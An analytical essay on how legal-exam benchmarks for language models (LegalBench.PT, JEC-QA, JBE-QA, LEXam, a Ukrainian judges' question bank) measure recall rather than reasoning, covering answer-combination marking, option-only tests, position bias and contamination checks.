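This "case" contains no facts to apply a rule to. The third option contradicts the stem. The first and last options fit the stem badly, because under either system the candidate with more votes should normally win. Someone who had never heard of the electoral college could find the correct answer by elimination, and someone who had heard of it would only need to remember it. The Lisbon examiners expected more, and their solution explains that states choose their representatives by majority, so winning the states with the most representatives matters more than the national vote total. The correct option omits the majority rule, although that rule explains much of the outcome.

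A family-law question labelled "multiple-choice" has a much more detailed story. Benedita owes €80,000 to the Algarve mafia, which is threatening to kill her. Artur promises to pay if she marries him by Valentine's Day, and she agrees in desperation. Eight months later she discovers that he is a criminal wanted by the Italian authorities for counterfeiting Gucci bags. The question asks which of these is a cause for annulling the marriage: lack of true love, moral coercion, age difference or lack of witnesses.

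A reader with no legal training can answer this question, because moral coercion is the only option that matches the death threats in the story. The story doesn't mention the couple's ages or whether witnesses were present, and few adults believe that a court will annul a marriage for lack of true love.

The original exam question was hard because of parts of the solution that the closed version drops. Students had to notice that Benedita's right to annul the marriage for coercion might already have expired. They also had to consider a second ground, her mistake about what kind of person Artur was. That meant asking whether a criminal past is an essential quality in a spouse, and whether her ignorance was excusable given that he was wanted in Italy and not in Portugal. The closed version would have tested much more law if its options had included "mistake about the spouse" and "none, because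 the time limit has passed".

The labels are also a poor guide in two other published examples. One true/false question follows a story about Adalberto, who is selling his restaurant, and Berta, who found him a buyer and wants to be paid. The test-taker must judge the statement that, in a mediation contract, the lack of an agreement on the amount of remuneration prevents payment of the commission. The statement is false, and a test-taker who knows the general rule can answer without reading the story. By contrast, one fill-in question does depend on its story. Nuno and Sofia marry in October 2023 and have a son, João, in November. The test-taker must complete the sentence "The paternity of João is, in principle, established by ___". The answer, the presumption of paternity, depends on noticing that the parents were already married when João was born.

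A few examples cannot show how common each kind of question is, but the lawyer on the team reviewed 64 questions that came with a problem statement and judged that 12 mainly tested reading comprehension rather than law. The team tried to use GPT-4o to filter out such questions but did not succeed.

### Knowledge and case questions in the Chinese judicial exam

*JEC-QA* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) gives a better view of the difference between knowledge and case analysis because it has many more questions. It contains 26,365 four-option questions from China's national judicial exam and from websites that help candidates prepare for it. It classes 9,761 as knowledge-driven, meaning they concern the definition or interpretation of a legal concept, and the other 16,604 as case-analysis questions, which describe a situation. About half of all the questions have more than one correct option.

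In one case-analysis example, Alice owes Bob 3,000 yuan and offers to pay him with 10,000 yuan in counterfeit notes, and Bob agrees. The options include selling counterfeit money and using counterfeit money. The correct answer is selling, probably because Bob knows the notes are fake and takes them at a discount. "Using" is a good distractor because a hasty reader who sees someone paying a debt with fake notes will probably choose it.

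Another example requires several steps. Bob, born on 27 February 1987, steals cash and a laptop on 27 February 2003 and kills a witness as he escapes. According to the legal passages printed with the question, a person under 16 does not commit the crimes of theft or robbery, and people reach a given age on the day after their birthday. Bob is therefore still 15 and guilty only of intentional homicide, though the answer would be different if he had stolen the laptop a day later.

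Zhong and colleagues say that both types of question require reasoning. Their example of a knowledge-driven question partly supports this. The question is which of four things counts as "property" in civil law: a trademark, a star in the sky, gold teeth or fish in a pond. The answer is the fish, and finding it requires applying a definition to particular objects. But their own analysis of what the questions require shows how different the two types are.

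| What answering requires | Knowledge-driven | Case-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Matching an option to the wording of a legal passage | 65.9% | 23.9% |
| Understanding a legal concept | 36.4% | 42.8% |
| Arithmetic | 4.6% | 14.9% |
| Combining several passages | 19.7% | 29.4% |
| Several steps of reasoning | 8.3% | 66.2% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one question can fall into several categories. The categories also depend on the test-taker being able to consult the relevant passages. A model that answers from memory has to recall the doctrine instead of matching an option to a passage.

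The human results support the same conclusion. Zhong and colleagues gave people with and without legal experience the passages that a search engine had found for each question. On knowledge-driven questions, the legal professionals scored 77.5% and the others 71.1%, a gap of about 6 points. On case-analysis questions, the scores were 84.7% and 58.0%, a gap of about 27 points. Skill in applying the law may explain some of that difference, but so may knowledge of the law. The search engine found every relevant passage for 60% of the knowledge-driven questions but only 39% of the case-analysis ones, and lawyers could supply the missing information from memory. Zhong and colleagues explain the lawyers' advantage this way.

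The 2019 models did badly on both types of question. The best scores were 25.4% on knowledge-driven questions and 29.1% on case analysis. Most models did slightly better on case analysis, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to its simpler concepts, such as theft and murder.

In more recent models the order has reversed. *LegalOne* (2026), which presents a family of models for Chinese law, reports scores for 15 models, including these six:

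| Model | Knowledge-driven | Case-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5 | 60.9 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.9 | 61.0 |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 69.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4 | 40.8 |
| LegalOne-8B | 63.2 | 61.5 |

All 15 models did better on the knowledge-driven questions than on the case-analysis ones, by between 1.4 and 8.9 points. Newer models exist, but this consistent gap is what one would expect if models had become better at remembering Chinese law than at using it. Questions with several correct answers do not explain the gap, because they make up 53% of the knowledge-driven questions and 47% of the case-analysis ones, so all-or-nothing marking should lower the knowledge-driven scores more. However, JEC-QA has been public for years, and training data may have included more of one question type than the other.

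GPT-4o's results are a reason for caution about LegalBench.PT. The model scored 84.6% on both multiple-choice and case-analysis questions in that benchmark, but 8 points lower on Chinese case questions than on Chinese knowledge questions. These results don't contradict each other, because the law and the language are different. But the Chinese comparison uses thousands of questions of each type, and exam writers intended its case questions as case questions.

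LegalOne-8B and Qwen3-8B start from the same base model. The LegalOne team trained its model on legal text and worked examples of legal reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. LegalOne-8B scores about 15 points higher than Qwen3-8B on knowledge-driven questions and 21 points higher on case analysis. The two question types therefore measure at least partly different things.

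### A Turkish cloze test as a test of reasoning

Cloze questions seem the closest of these formats to pure recall, but some researchers say they test reasoning. *HukukBERT* (Öztürk, Türkoğlu and Buz-Yalug, 2026) calls its Turkish Legal Cloze Test "a strict probe for legal reasoning". The test has 750 passages written by language models, each with one legal term missing. In CaseHOLD, an American cloze benchmark, models choose the legal holding that fits a gap in a judicial opinion.

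The items they print do not match this description. One, in translation, defines the property that passes to the heirs as a whole by law when a person dies, and leaves a blank for its name. The answer is *tereke*, the technical term for an estate, but several general-purpose models chose *miras*, the everyday word for an inheritance. A lawyer needs to know the difference, but a student could prepare for this question with a glossary because it gives the definition and requires only the matching word.

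A second item, "As a rule, only ___ are subject to bankruptcy", tests the Turkish rule that bankruptcy is in principle for merchants. This is a legal rule and not just a word, but the test-taker still only has to recall it. Öztürk and colleagues' own model, HukukBERT, gave "debtor" a probability of 0.16 and "merchants" 0.13, which they count as a success.

HukukBERT led the test with 84.4%, against 78.8% for the next best model and 61.6% for the weakest. Even the weakest had the right term among its first three choices 91.2% of the time, so the models differed in how often they ranked the exact term above its near-synonyms. HukukBERT is a small model of 123 million parameters that cannot write text or set out an argument. The test closely resembles its training, which consisted of filling in hidden words in Turkish legal documents, with special attention to a list of over 40,000 legal terms.

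Öztürk and colleagues argue that new passages rule out contamination, since no model could have seen them in training. This reasonably addresses the concern that a model remembered the test item, but HukukBERT could still have recalled doctrine, because its training text included Turkish legislation and legal scholarship, where the same definitions and rules appear.

They also say that the cloze scores are consistent with results on a practical task, dividing court decisions into parts such as claim, reasoning and ruling. HukukBERT was best at both, but the order of the other two models they compared was reversed. BERTurk-Legal beat BERTurk-128k on the cloze test, 75.5% to 71.9%, but divided a smaller share of decisions without error, 81.9% to 84.3%. Three models are too few to establish much either way, and dividing a judgment into sections does little to test whether a model can apply law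 to facts.

Cloze questions can also test rule application. Öztürk and colleagues mention that general models confuse *istinaf*, a form of appeal, with *itiraz*, an objection. A passage could describe a judgment and what the losing party wants, and leave the name of the remedy blank. The test-taker would have to work out which remedy the facts allow, much as the Lisbon question about João requires noticing when his parents married.

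## True/false statements, answer combinations and the number of options

Someone who guesses at a true/false statement has an even chance of being right. Examiners can cut that chance by asking about several statements together and giving full marks only if every judgement is correct. Three statements have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of true and false, and five have 32. Models score much lower on these combined questions than on single statements, and some researchers take this as a sign that the combined questions require more reasoning.

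### Combined questions in the Japanese bar exam

The short-answer part of Japan's bar exam covers the Constitution, the Civil Code and the Penal Code. Most of its questions give a set of statements on one topic. *JBE-QA* (Cao, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) includes a question on equality under the law with three statements and eight numbered options, one for each combination of true and false. All three statements are false, so the answer is option 8.

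Other questions ask which pair of statements is right, or which is wrong. One on inheritance asks which two of five statements are wrong, and each of its five options names a pair. Such reference-style options, for example "A and C", point to statements in the stem and have no legal content of their own, so a test-taker can't pick one just because it sounds like law. But pairs make elimination easy. One of the inheritance statements is that an unmarried partner becomes an heir, and anyone who is sure that this is wrong can discard every option that leaves it out.

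To make JBE-QA, Cao and colleagues split the exam papers from 2015 to 2024 into 3,464 single true/false items. They left out 52 questions that they could not convert, 46 of them on the Penal Code. If some of those questions had parts that depended on one another, the split also removed some of the reasoning the exam requires.

They chose the short-answer test because they think it concerns legal knowledge more than its application, which the exam's essays test more fully. They add that its questions take relatively few reasoning steps, while legal practice involves applying the law to longer sets of facts. Under the *Bar Examination Act* (1949), in Japanese Law Translation's English version, the test has the broader purpose of showing whether candidates have both expert legal knowledge and the "ability to make legal deductions". The Act also includes a warning against excessive emphasis on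 knowledge.

Questions from the 2024 paper support both descriptions. One statement is that, according to precedent, the Constitution guarantees foreign residents the freedom to travel abroad temporarily. This is false, but a test-taker can hardly work that out without knowing the case law. Another question is whether sitting a university entrance exam in another person's name is forgery of a private document. It is, and a test-taker who doesn't remember a precedent with the same facts has to match the facts to the crime.

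All 26 models that Cao and colleagues tested got the following item wrong. A man who lives alone in a house he owns burns it down for the insurance money and endangers the public. The statement is that he is guilty of arson of an uninhabited building belonging to another person. It is true because courts count a building as uninhabited if nobody except the offender lives there, and the Penal Code treats an insured building burned by its owner as if it were someone else's. Cao and colleagues conclude that the models may not have known these rules and relied on the ordinary meaning of the words, by which the house is neither uninhabited nor another person's. A model that knew both rules would still have to apply them to the house, but that takes little reasoning.

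Models did better when they could reason before answering. With four worked examples in the prompt, turning reasoning on raised Claude Opus 4.1's F1 score from 0.799 to 0.861 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.751 to 0.828. This suggests that some items require more than instant recall, although extra reasoning may also help a model recall a rule.

The lower scores are hard to interpret. Since 47.6% of the statements are true, a model that always answered "true" would have an F1 score of 0.645. Ten of the 26 models scored below that without worked examples. Four of the ten were Claude models that often added explanations when told to output only 1 or 0, and Cao and colleagues counted these answers as "false".

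### Keeping the questions whole

*Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (Shin, 2026) kept the original questions and the official marking. When a question asks for separate judgements on three or more statements, a candidate loses two points for one error and all the points for two. On a four-point question with five statements, four correct judgements therefore earn two points and three earn none.

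Shin collected 460 whole questions from 2019 to 2024. He trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on the earlier years and tested it on the 2024 exam. He also trained a separate copy on JBE-QA's single statements. The models had to give only the answer. Shin then gave the same model the question again with its own answer and told it to correct the answer only if it was clearly wrong. He calls this step self-verification.

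These are average scores over three runs, out of 175. The pass mark was 93.

| GPT-4.1 | First answer | After self-verification |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training, five examples in the prompt | 68.3 | 76.3 |
| Trained on single statements | 64.0 | 80.7 |
| Trained on whole questions | 92.3 | 94.7 |

Despite the paper's title, most of the improvement came from training on whole questions, which added 24 points. Self-verification then added 2.4 points, roughly the value of one question. This lifted the average above the pass mark, but the model still got only 49% of its answers exactly right. In *XLaw-JP-27B*, a later report by the same researcher on a different model, self-verification did not help. It also found that one system's score on a single exam paper could vary by 10 to 16 points between runs.

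Shin argues that training on single statements failed because it never required the model to judge several statements together. But some of the lost points had little to do with law. The model trained on single statements answered one three-statement question with four digits. Self-verification added nearly 17 points to its score, 13 of them in constitutional law, without giving it any new legal material. The model apparently had trouble with the answer format or made mistakes it could correct on a second look. Shin suggests that training on whole questions may have helped the model use knowledge it already had, since a few hundred questions could not have taught it all the law in the exam.

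Combining statements can also change which subject looks hardest. On JBE-QA's single statements, constitutional law was always a model's best or second-best subject. On the whole 2024 paper, GPT-4.1 with no examples earned 16% of the points in constitutional law, 43% in civil law and 54% in criminal law. Question type may explain part of this. In the examples Shin prints, the constitutional-law question requires judging every statement, while the civil-law question requires choosing a pair. XLaw-JP-27B earned 86% of the points on pair questions but only 33% on questions with a table of true/false combinations.

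The combined format is no longer much of an obstacle for the strongest models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 173 out of 175 on the 2024 paper and 171 on the 2026 paper, where human candidates averaged 118.

### The same Swiss questions with 4, 8, 16 and 32 options

Researchers can test how the number of options affects a score by keeping the questions the same and changing only the options. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) did this in *LEXam* with exams from the University of Zurich. The benchmark also has 2,841 open questions that require written answers.

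The closed questions started as 398 multiple-choice and 363 true/false questions. Three members of the team separated them by hand into stems and statements. They then generated new questions by drawing two to five statements at random and asking which were correct. The correct answer lists exactly the correct statements, and the distractors are wrong combinations chosen at random. This produced 4,696 questions from the original 761. The same statement can appear in several of them, so they provide less independent evidence than 4,696 separately written questions would.

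To test the effect of the number of options, the team used 385 questions with five statements each. They kept the stem and the order of the statements fixed and offered 4, 8, 16 or all 32 true/false combinations. The models date from 2024 and 2025. The second figure in each cell is the score corrected for chance.

| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6 / 58 | 51.6 / 45 | 45.2 / 42 | 35.6 / 34 |
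| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9 / 48 | 48.6 / 41 | 40.4 / 36 | 33.0 / 31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0 / 44 | 42.3 / 34 | 33.2 / 29 | 26.3 / 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6 / 45 | 36.1 / 27 | 28.9 / 24 | 16.0 / 13 |
| GPT-4o | 53.7 / 38 | 36.4 / 27 | 22.6 / 17 | 21.8 / 19 |

Gemini's corrected score falls from 58 to 34 as the number of options grows, whereas it would stay about the same if blind guessing were the whole explanation. The correction does not account for elimination, and someone who can judge only some of the five statements can still rule out some options.

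### What partial knowledge is worth

Suppose a model can reliably judge two of the five statements but can only guess on the other three. Eight of the 32 true/false combinations are consistent with those two judgments. If the question offers all 32 as options, the model has to guess among those eight and is right 12.5% of the time.

With four options, the key appears beside three distractors drawn from the 31 wrong combinations. Only seven of the 31 fit what the model knows. The chance that none of the three distractors fits is

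(24/31) × (23/30) × (22/29) ≈ 0.45

In that case the model finds the key by elimination alone. Exactly one distractor fits 43% of the time, leaving a guess between two options, and two fit 11% of the time, leaving a guess among three. All three fit less than 1% of the time. Overall, the model is right about 70% of the time.

The same calculation for other amounts of knowledge gives these expected scores, in per cent:

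| Statements known for certain | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 12.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 47 | 25 | 12.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 70 | 47 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 86 | 70 | 47 | 25 |
| 4 | 95 | 89 | 76 | 50 |

The score of a model that can reliably judge two statements in five falls from 70% to 12.5% with no change in its ability. Gemini's score starts at about the same level but falls much less, probably because it could reliably judge all five statements on some questions and few on others. A model that could reliably judge all five on 31% of the questions and only one on the rest would score about 64%, 48%, 40% and 35%. Those scores are fairly close to Gemini's, though other mixtures would fit too.

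Gemini's results in public law, where most of the questions come from tax courses, show how much four options can overstate a model's knowledge. Gemini scored 55.2% with four options but only 12.4% with all 32. A model that was sure of only two in every five statements and guessed the rest would get about the same score with 32 options.

The 32-option score can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model judges each statement correctly with probability *p* and its errors are independent, it gets all five right with probability *p*⁵. Gemini's 35.6% then implies

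*p* = 0.356^(1/5) ≈ 0.81

So Gemini would get about 81% on the same statements presented one at a time, and GPT-4o, which scored 21.8%, would get about 74%. The errors are probably not independent, since a model that knows little tax law will make several mistakes in the same tax question. If Gemini knew some questions completely and guessed on all the others, its accuracy per statement would be only about 67%. However its errors were distributed, that accuracy could not be above 87%, because every failed question contains at least one wrong judgement.

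The Japanese results give a rough check on this arithmetic. In a test by XLaw-JP-27B's developer, the underlying model judged 79.5% of single Civil Code statements correctly, using statutes found by a search system. At that rate, five judgements in a row would all be right 32% of the time, close to the 33% of points that XLaw-JP-27B earned on combination tables. The two sets of questions cover different law, so the close match is partly luck. Supplying the right article raised accuracy on the single statements only to 80.6%, so most of the errors were not failures to find the article.

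### Two readings of the fall

Fan and colleagues designed the test to find out whether models understood the law or just benefited from weak distractors. They conclude that the fall points to guessing and reliance on misleading cues, and that ordinary multiple-choice tests may be overly optimistic. The arithmetic supports the warning about optimism, since a test-taker who knows two statements in five can score about 70% when choosing among four random combinations. The prompt also told the models to eliminate incorrect answers and explain why each was wrong.

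The fall may also reflect stricter marking. The stem and the five statements are the same with 4 options as with 32, so the legal content does not change. Adding options makes it harder to find the answer by elimination, so the model needs to know more of the statements to be sure of it. On this reading, a model that remembers 81% of the relevant rules scores well on single statements and poorly on sets of five, and neither score indicates how it reached its judgements.

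These two readings are largely compatible, because a model that gets less help from elimination is marked more strictly on what it knows. They differ over what a low 32-option score shows. "Guessing" suggests that the model understood little, but it may have judged four in five statements correctly.

Researchers could learn more by giving a model the same statements one at a time. If the 32-option score is close to what the single-statement results predict, the combined format only makes the marking stricter. If it is much lower, the model has trouble handling the statements together. *XLaw-JP-27B* found that splitting exam questions into separate statements did not improve the model's score. Splitting should have helped if most of the model's errors had come from combining correct judgements wrongly.

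Some models have trouble with the combined format, however, and output length can be the reason. Qwen3-Swallow, a Japanese model that reasons at length before it answers, did better than XLaw-JP-27B on a sample of single statements. On whole exam questions, it often reached its output limit, and it gave no readable answer to 12% of them. It failed the 2026 exam, while XLaw-JP-27B passed. Length may also have affected the Swiss test, because explaining why each wrong option is wrong takes three explanations with four options and 31 with all 32.

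Even if more options only make the marking stricter, they can reveal differences that don't show up with four. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 both scored about 58% with four options, but with 32 options GPT-4.1 scored ten points higher than DeepSeek-V3. This is probably because GPT-4.1 judged all five statements correctly more often, while DeepSeek-V3 relied more on elimination. The 32-option scores are therefore more useful for choosing between the two models for work in which every point must be right.

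### Questions that ask which statements are wrong

Some LEXam questions ask which statements are incorrect. On 16-option questions, all the models did significantly worse when the question was phrased this way, and small models did about as well as random guessing. The drop was especially large for reasoning models, a result Fan and colleagues call counterintuitive. On all 16-option questions, negative and affirmative, the best scores were 52.5% for GPT-5.2 and 52.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

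A negative question requires the same legal knowledge as an affirmative one, plus a reversal at the end. A model that judges all five statements correctly but does not reverse its answer will pick the opposite of the key and score zero. The drop therefore suggests that part of the score depends more on careful reading than on legal knowledge or reasoning. But the negative questions are not rewritten versions of the affirmative ones, so they may also cover harder law. A cleaner test would use the same questions in both forms, which would be easy with reference-style options because only the key would need to change.

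### Harder without requiring more reasoning

A test-taker can judge the statements in Shin's printed examples of the Japanese questions one at a time, although the statements are marked jointly and Shin describes the questions as requiring joint evaluation. The inheritance question asks, among other things, whether an unmarried partner inherits, whether a child born after the father's death inherits, and whether destroying a will without an improper motive disqualifies an heir. None of these answers depends on the others, so a candidate who remembers five sentences from a textbook can answer the question.

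Requiring all five answers to be right lowers scores because it gives a model more chances to make a mistake, as it would in a vocabulary test. A model that recalls each rule correctly 99% of the time gets 95% of five-statement sets right, and one that does so 80% of the time gets 33%. This gap reflects how reliable their recall is, even if neither model has applied a rule to facts. The requirement also lowers scores on questions that do require application, such as five versions of the arson case with different owners, occupants and insurance.

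Combining statements requires reasoning only if the statements depend on one another. In the BusinessMart example, one statement might be that the company's principal place of business is in California, and another that a Californian cannot use diversity jurisdiction to sue the company in federal court. A test-taker can derive the second from the first by taking the rule a step further. The combination would then check whether the test-taker's answers were consistent, which single true/false items cannot do.

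## Hiding the question to see what the options give away

When an option is a complete legal statement, a test-taker can judge it without reading the question, for example by noticing that it mentions a deadline no statute contains. In the option-only test, researchers measure how well a model can answer this way by deleting the question, showing the model only the options, and counting how often it picks the right one.

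### The test's origins

Researchers tried something similar on people before there were language models to test. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, college students answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university admission test, with the passages removed. They scored well above chance, and those who did better tended to have higher verbal SAT scores. The students were probably using a real verbal skill other than comprehension of the passages.

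Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, applied the idea to large language models. They gave four open models only the answer options from three general benchmarks, and compared their scores with the score from always choosing the most common letter in the answer key. The models beat this baseline in 11 of 12 cases. LLaMA-2 did best, with 58.5% on HellaSwag, a commonsense test. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the models may have recognized the correct answers by their style.

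To find the cause, they first tested for memory by showing the question with four identical or blank options, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models scored at about the baseline. They then asked the models to judge each option alone. On two of the benchmarks this worked less well than showing all four together, so the models were probably comparing options. Finally, they asked the models to guess the missing question and answer it, which worked about as well as the plain option-only prompt. In 43 cases LLaMA-2 guessed a question that the options could answer and then chose the correct option, and 42% of those guessed questions meant the same as the original.

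### Eight tries at 11,990 Ukrainian questions

Ovcharov applied the test to law on a much larger scale. Ukraine's Higher Qualification Commission of Judges publishes the questions and official answers it uses to test candidates for appellate courts. The bank he used, from July 2024, has 11,990 usable questions with four options each. He told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, that the options belonged to a hidden legal question and asked for the letter most likely to be correct. He did this eight times per question, shuffling the options each time.

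If the options gave nothing away, each try would succeed with probability 0.25, and the chance of exactly *k* correct answers in eight tries would follow the binomial formula

*P*(*k*) = C(8, *k*) × 0.25^*k* × 0.75^(8−*k*)

where C(8, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tries out of eight. The table compares this with what happened.

| Correct answers in eight tries | Questions expected by chance | Questions observed |
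|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 (10.0%) | 3,517 (29.3%) |
| Five or more | 327 (2.7%) | 3,853 (32.1%) |
| All eight | 0.2 | 1,419 (11.8%) |

The expected numbers are slightly off because the random orders sometimes repeated, and Haiku usually answers a repeated prompt the same way. Counting only seven independent tries raises the last expected number from 0.2 to 0.7 questions, which makes no practical difference.

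Haiku's average of 38.3% therefore combines two opposite effects. On some questions, the options led it to the correct answer almost regardless of their order. On others, it was never right. This happened nearly three times as often as chance predicts, so Haiku must often have chosen the same wrong option wherever it appeared. The options influenced Haiku's choices on many more questions than we could tell from the average alone.

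### Subtracting the position habit

Shuffling the options eight times largely cancels out a model's tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list. But it is expensive, and Ovcharov gave other models each question only once, in the published order. For this part of the study, he used the 8,128 questions left after he removed those Haiku could usually answer without the stem.

The key is option A in 29.0% of these questions, so a model that always answered A would score 29.0% without reading anything. To correct for this, Ovcharov worked out what each model's habit would earn by itself. If a model picks position *j* in a share *q*ⱼ of its answers, and the key is there in a share *k*ⱼ of the questions, the habit earns

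*h* = *q*₁*k*₁ + *q*₂*k*₂ + *q*₃*k*₃ + *q*₄*k*₄

Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, picked A 92% of the time, B almost never, C 7% and D 1%. The key is at those positions in 29.0%, 24.5%, 24.1% and 22.3% of the questions, so

*h* ≈ 0.92 × 0.290 + 0 × 0.245 + 0.07 × 0.241 + 0.01 × 0.223 ≈ 0.286

Ovcharov's unrounded figure for what Llama would score from its letter habit alone is 28.7%. Llama scored 29.2%, so its result is almost entirely habit and shows little ability to recognise correct options. GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, spread its answers almost evenly over the four letters. That habit alone would score 25.0%, but the model scored 51.5%.

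| Model | Option-only accuracy (%) | Expected from habit (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5 | 25.0 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3 | 25.3 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 24.4 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | 23.8 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4 | 24.3 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 28.7 | 0.5 |

The excesses come from unrounded figures. Of the 18 models he tested besides Haiku, only the top four in the table had an excess above 3.1 points. A low excess shows that a model did not use the options' content, though it might have been able to. If a model answers A nearly every time, its answers are little evidence of what it can recognise.

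Ovcharov also checked the correction in a way that does not depend on where the keys fall. He took 400 of the questions and put the key in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy with the key at position *j* is *q*ⱼ, the share of the time it picks that position. The four shares add up to 1, so the four accuracies must average 25%, however strongly the model favors some positions.

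Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favored the last option over the first. It was right 65.0% of the time when the correct answer came last and 12.2% when it came first. Its average of 35.7% was still above chance, so it was also using the content of the options. GPT-5.6 averaged 50.2%. Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 27.1%, which is within the range of chance.

The 51.5% understates how often GPT-5.6 could answer correctly without the stem, because it leaves out the questions that Haiku found easiest. On a sample of 200 of these discarded questions, GPT-5.6 scored 78.9% without the stem. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 60% for the whole bank. Corrected for chance, that score is 0.47, compared with about 0.95 when GPT-5.6 saw the full questions. GPT-5.6 could therefore get almost half of its above-chance score on this exam, which looks like legal ability, from the options alone.

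### Length, quotation, prompts and reasoning

Length is the simplest possible cue, but it hardly helps here. Examiners often write a longer and more careful key, yet these keys are on average only 2.6 characters longer than the distractors. Always choosing the longest option scores 27.8%, and choosing the one with the most words scores 30.1%.

Another possibility is that examiners copied the keys from statutes and made up the distractors. Ovcharov searched 280,059 texts of Ukrainian legislation for the first twelve words or so of every option and found 58.0% of the keys and 43.8% of the distractors. In 19.6% of the questions, the search found exactly one of the four options, and that option was the key 65.1% of the time. Counting all other questions as wrong, he gives the search an overall accuracy of 12.8%, below chance, and concludes that copying is not the explanation.

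This figure understates the search's accuracy, because it counts every question without a single match as wrong. A test-taker who followed the search when it gave one match and guessed on the rest would get about 0.128 + 0.804 × 0.25, or 33%. That is closer to Haiku's 38.3% than to chance. Better evidence against quotation comes from a smaller sample of 199 questions. Haiku did somewhat better when the key was verbatim statute text, Sonnet did somewhat worse, and both differences could be chance. GPT-5.6's score is also far above 33%, even on the questions that remained after filtering.

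The wording of the prompt had little effect on the scores. Ovcharov tried five versions of the prompt on 400 questions, including one that left out the word "legal" and one that described the task as guessing. GPT-5.6 scored between 46.3% and 52.4%, Sonnet scored between 31.0% and 34.3%, and Nova Pro stayed around chance. Replacing the letters A to D with Cyrillic letters or numbers changed the scores by less than 3 points.

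It is less clear whether reasoning helps a model find the key from the options alone. When Ovcharov asked Sonnet to reason step by step, its accuracy with the question rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Its option-only accuracy rose from 34.3% to 38.8%, a difference that could be chance. DeepSeek R1 reasoned at length and still scored about 23% without the question. Long reasoning is therefore neither necessary nor enough for a model to find the key among the options. But it may help the strongest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 6 points higher at its default reasoning setting than at the low setting used for the table. The same comparison can't be made with reasoning off for GPT-5.6, because its reasoning cannot be switched off.

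Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found a similar pattern outside law. They tested 12 models on three general benchmarks. Reasoning usually improved accuracy when the models saw the question, but when they saw only the answer options, it improved accuracy in only 15 of the 36 model-benchmark pairs.

### Did the models remember the bank?

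The Ukrainian questions and answers had been public since July 2024, so the strong models could have seen them in training. Ovcharov tested for this by showing a model the question with one wrong answer hidden and asking it to reproduce the missing text word for word. He reasoned that nobody can derive a wrong answer from the law, because the examiner invented it, so a model that reproduces one has probably seen the question before.

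On 406 suitable questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the hidden distractor almost exactly in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%. Some of these models' training data may therefore have included the bank. But in the option-only test, Gemini did 3.3 points worse and GPT-5.4 did 5.3 points worse on the questions whose distractors each could reproduce. They should have done better on those questions if memory of the items explained their success.

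These differences are very uncertain, because the models reproduced so few distractors. For Gemini, the data are compatible with anything from 20 points worse to 14 points better. Ovcharov did not run the probe on GPT-5.6, the model with the largest excess. Some distractors are real legal rules that answer a different question, so a model could sometimes reproduce one from its knowledge of the law.

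Ovcharov also tested GPT-4o, whose training data reportedly end in October 2023, before the bank appeared. Its excess was only 1.2 points, which fits the theory that newer models have memorized the bank, but GPT-4o is also a weaker model and may have scored low for that reason. A strong model trained only on data from before July 2024 would distinguish between these explanations, but he didn't have one.

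Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, attribute most option-only success on general benchmarks to contamination. In one experiment, they trained LLaMA-3-8B on test questions from a Chinese benchmark. Its option-only accuracy rose from 33.3% to 62.9% in the 15 subjects it had trained on, but only from 32.0% to 34.4% in 15 others. This shows that contamination can produce option-only success, but not how much it contributes in models that weren't deliberately trained on the test.

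Cao, Pan and colleagues also replaced each question's distractors with distractors from other questions in the same subject. The option-only accuracy of Qwen2-72B, an Alibaba model, on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3%. They suspect that the models had memorised particular sets of options. But a model that works out the missing question from the options would also do worse, since unrelated distractors contain fewer clues to the question.

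### What a child under 14 may do alone

One of the Ukrainian questions asks which of these acts a person under 14 may perform independently:

- (a) exercise property rights in their protected intellectual work;
- (b) use money deposited in a bank in their own name;
- (c) carry out small everyday transactions;
- (d) carry out various everyday transactions.

The correct answer is (c), which follows the wording of Article 31 of Ukraine's Civil Code. The examiner made (d) by changing one word, from *dribni* (small) to *rizni* (various). The change is easy to miss in Ukrainian, but anyone who knows the code will notice that "various everyday transactions" is not a legal category. Option (a) also alters the article, which gives young children personal non-property rights in their creative work, such as the right to be named as its author, but not property rights.

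Ovcharov writes that telling these options apart requires knowing the code, not reading the question. Knowing the code is enough to rule out (d), but choosing among (a), (b) and (c) also requires knowing the child's age. According to Notaries of Europe's *The Vulnerable in Ukraine*, minors aged 14 to 18 may manage their own bank deposits, exercise intellectual property rights in their creative work, and do everything a younger child may do. So (a), (b) and (c) would all be correct for a 15-year-old.

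A good lawyer could work out the age in the hidden question. All the options concern things the code lets young people do alone, and the question has only one correct answer. If it asked what a 15-year-old may do, three options would be correct. If it asked about a child under 14, only (c) would be. This takes legal knowledge and some clever reasoning, but the lawyer would be using that reasoning to infer what the examiner asked.

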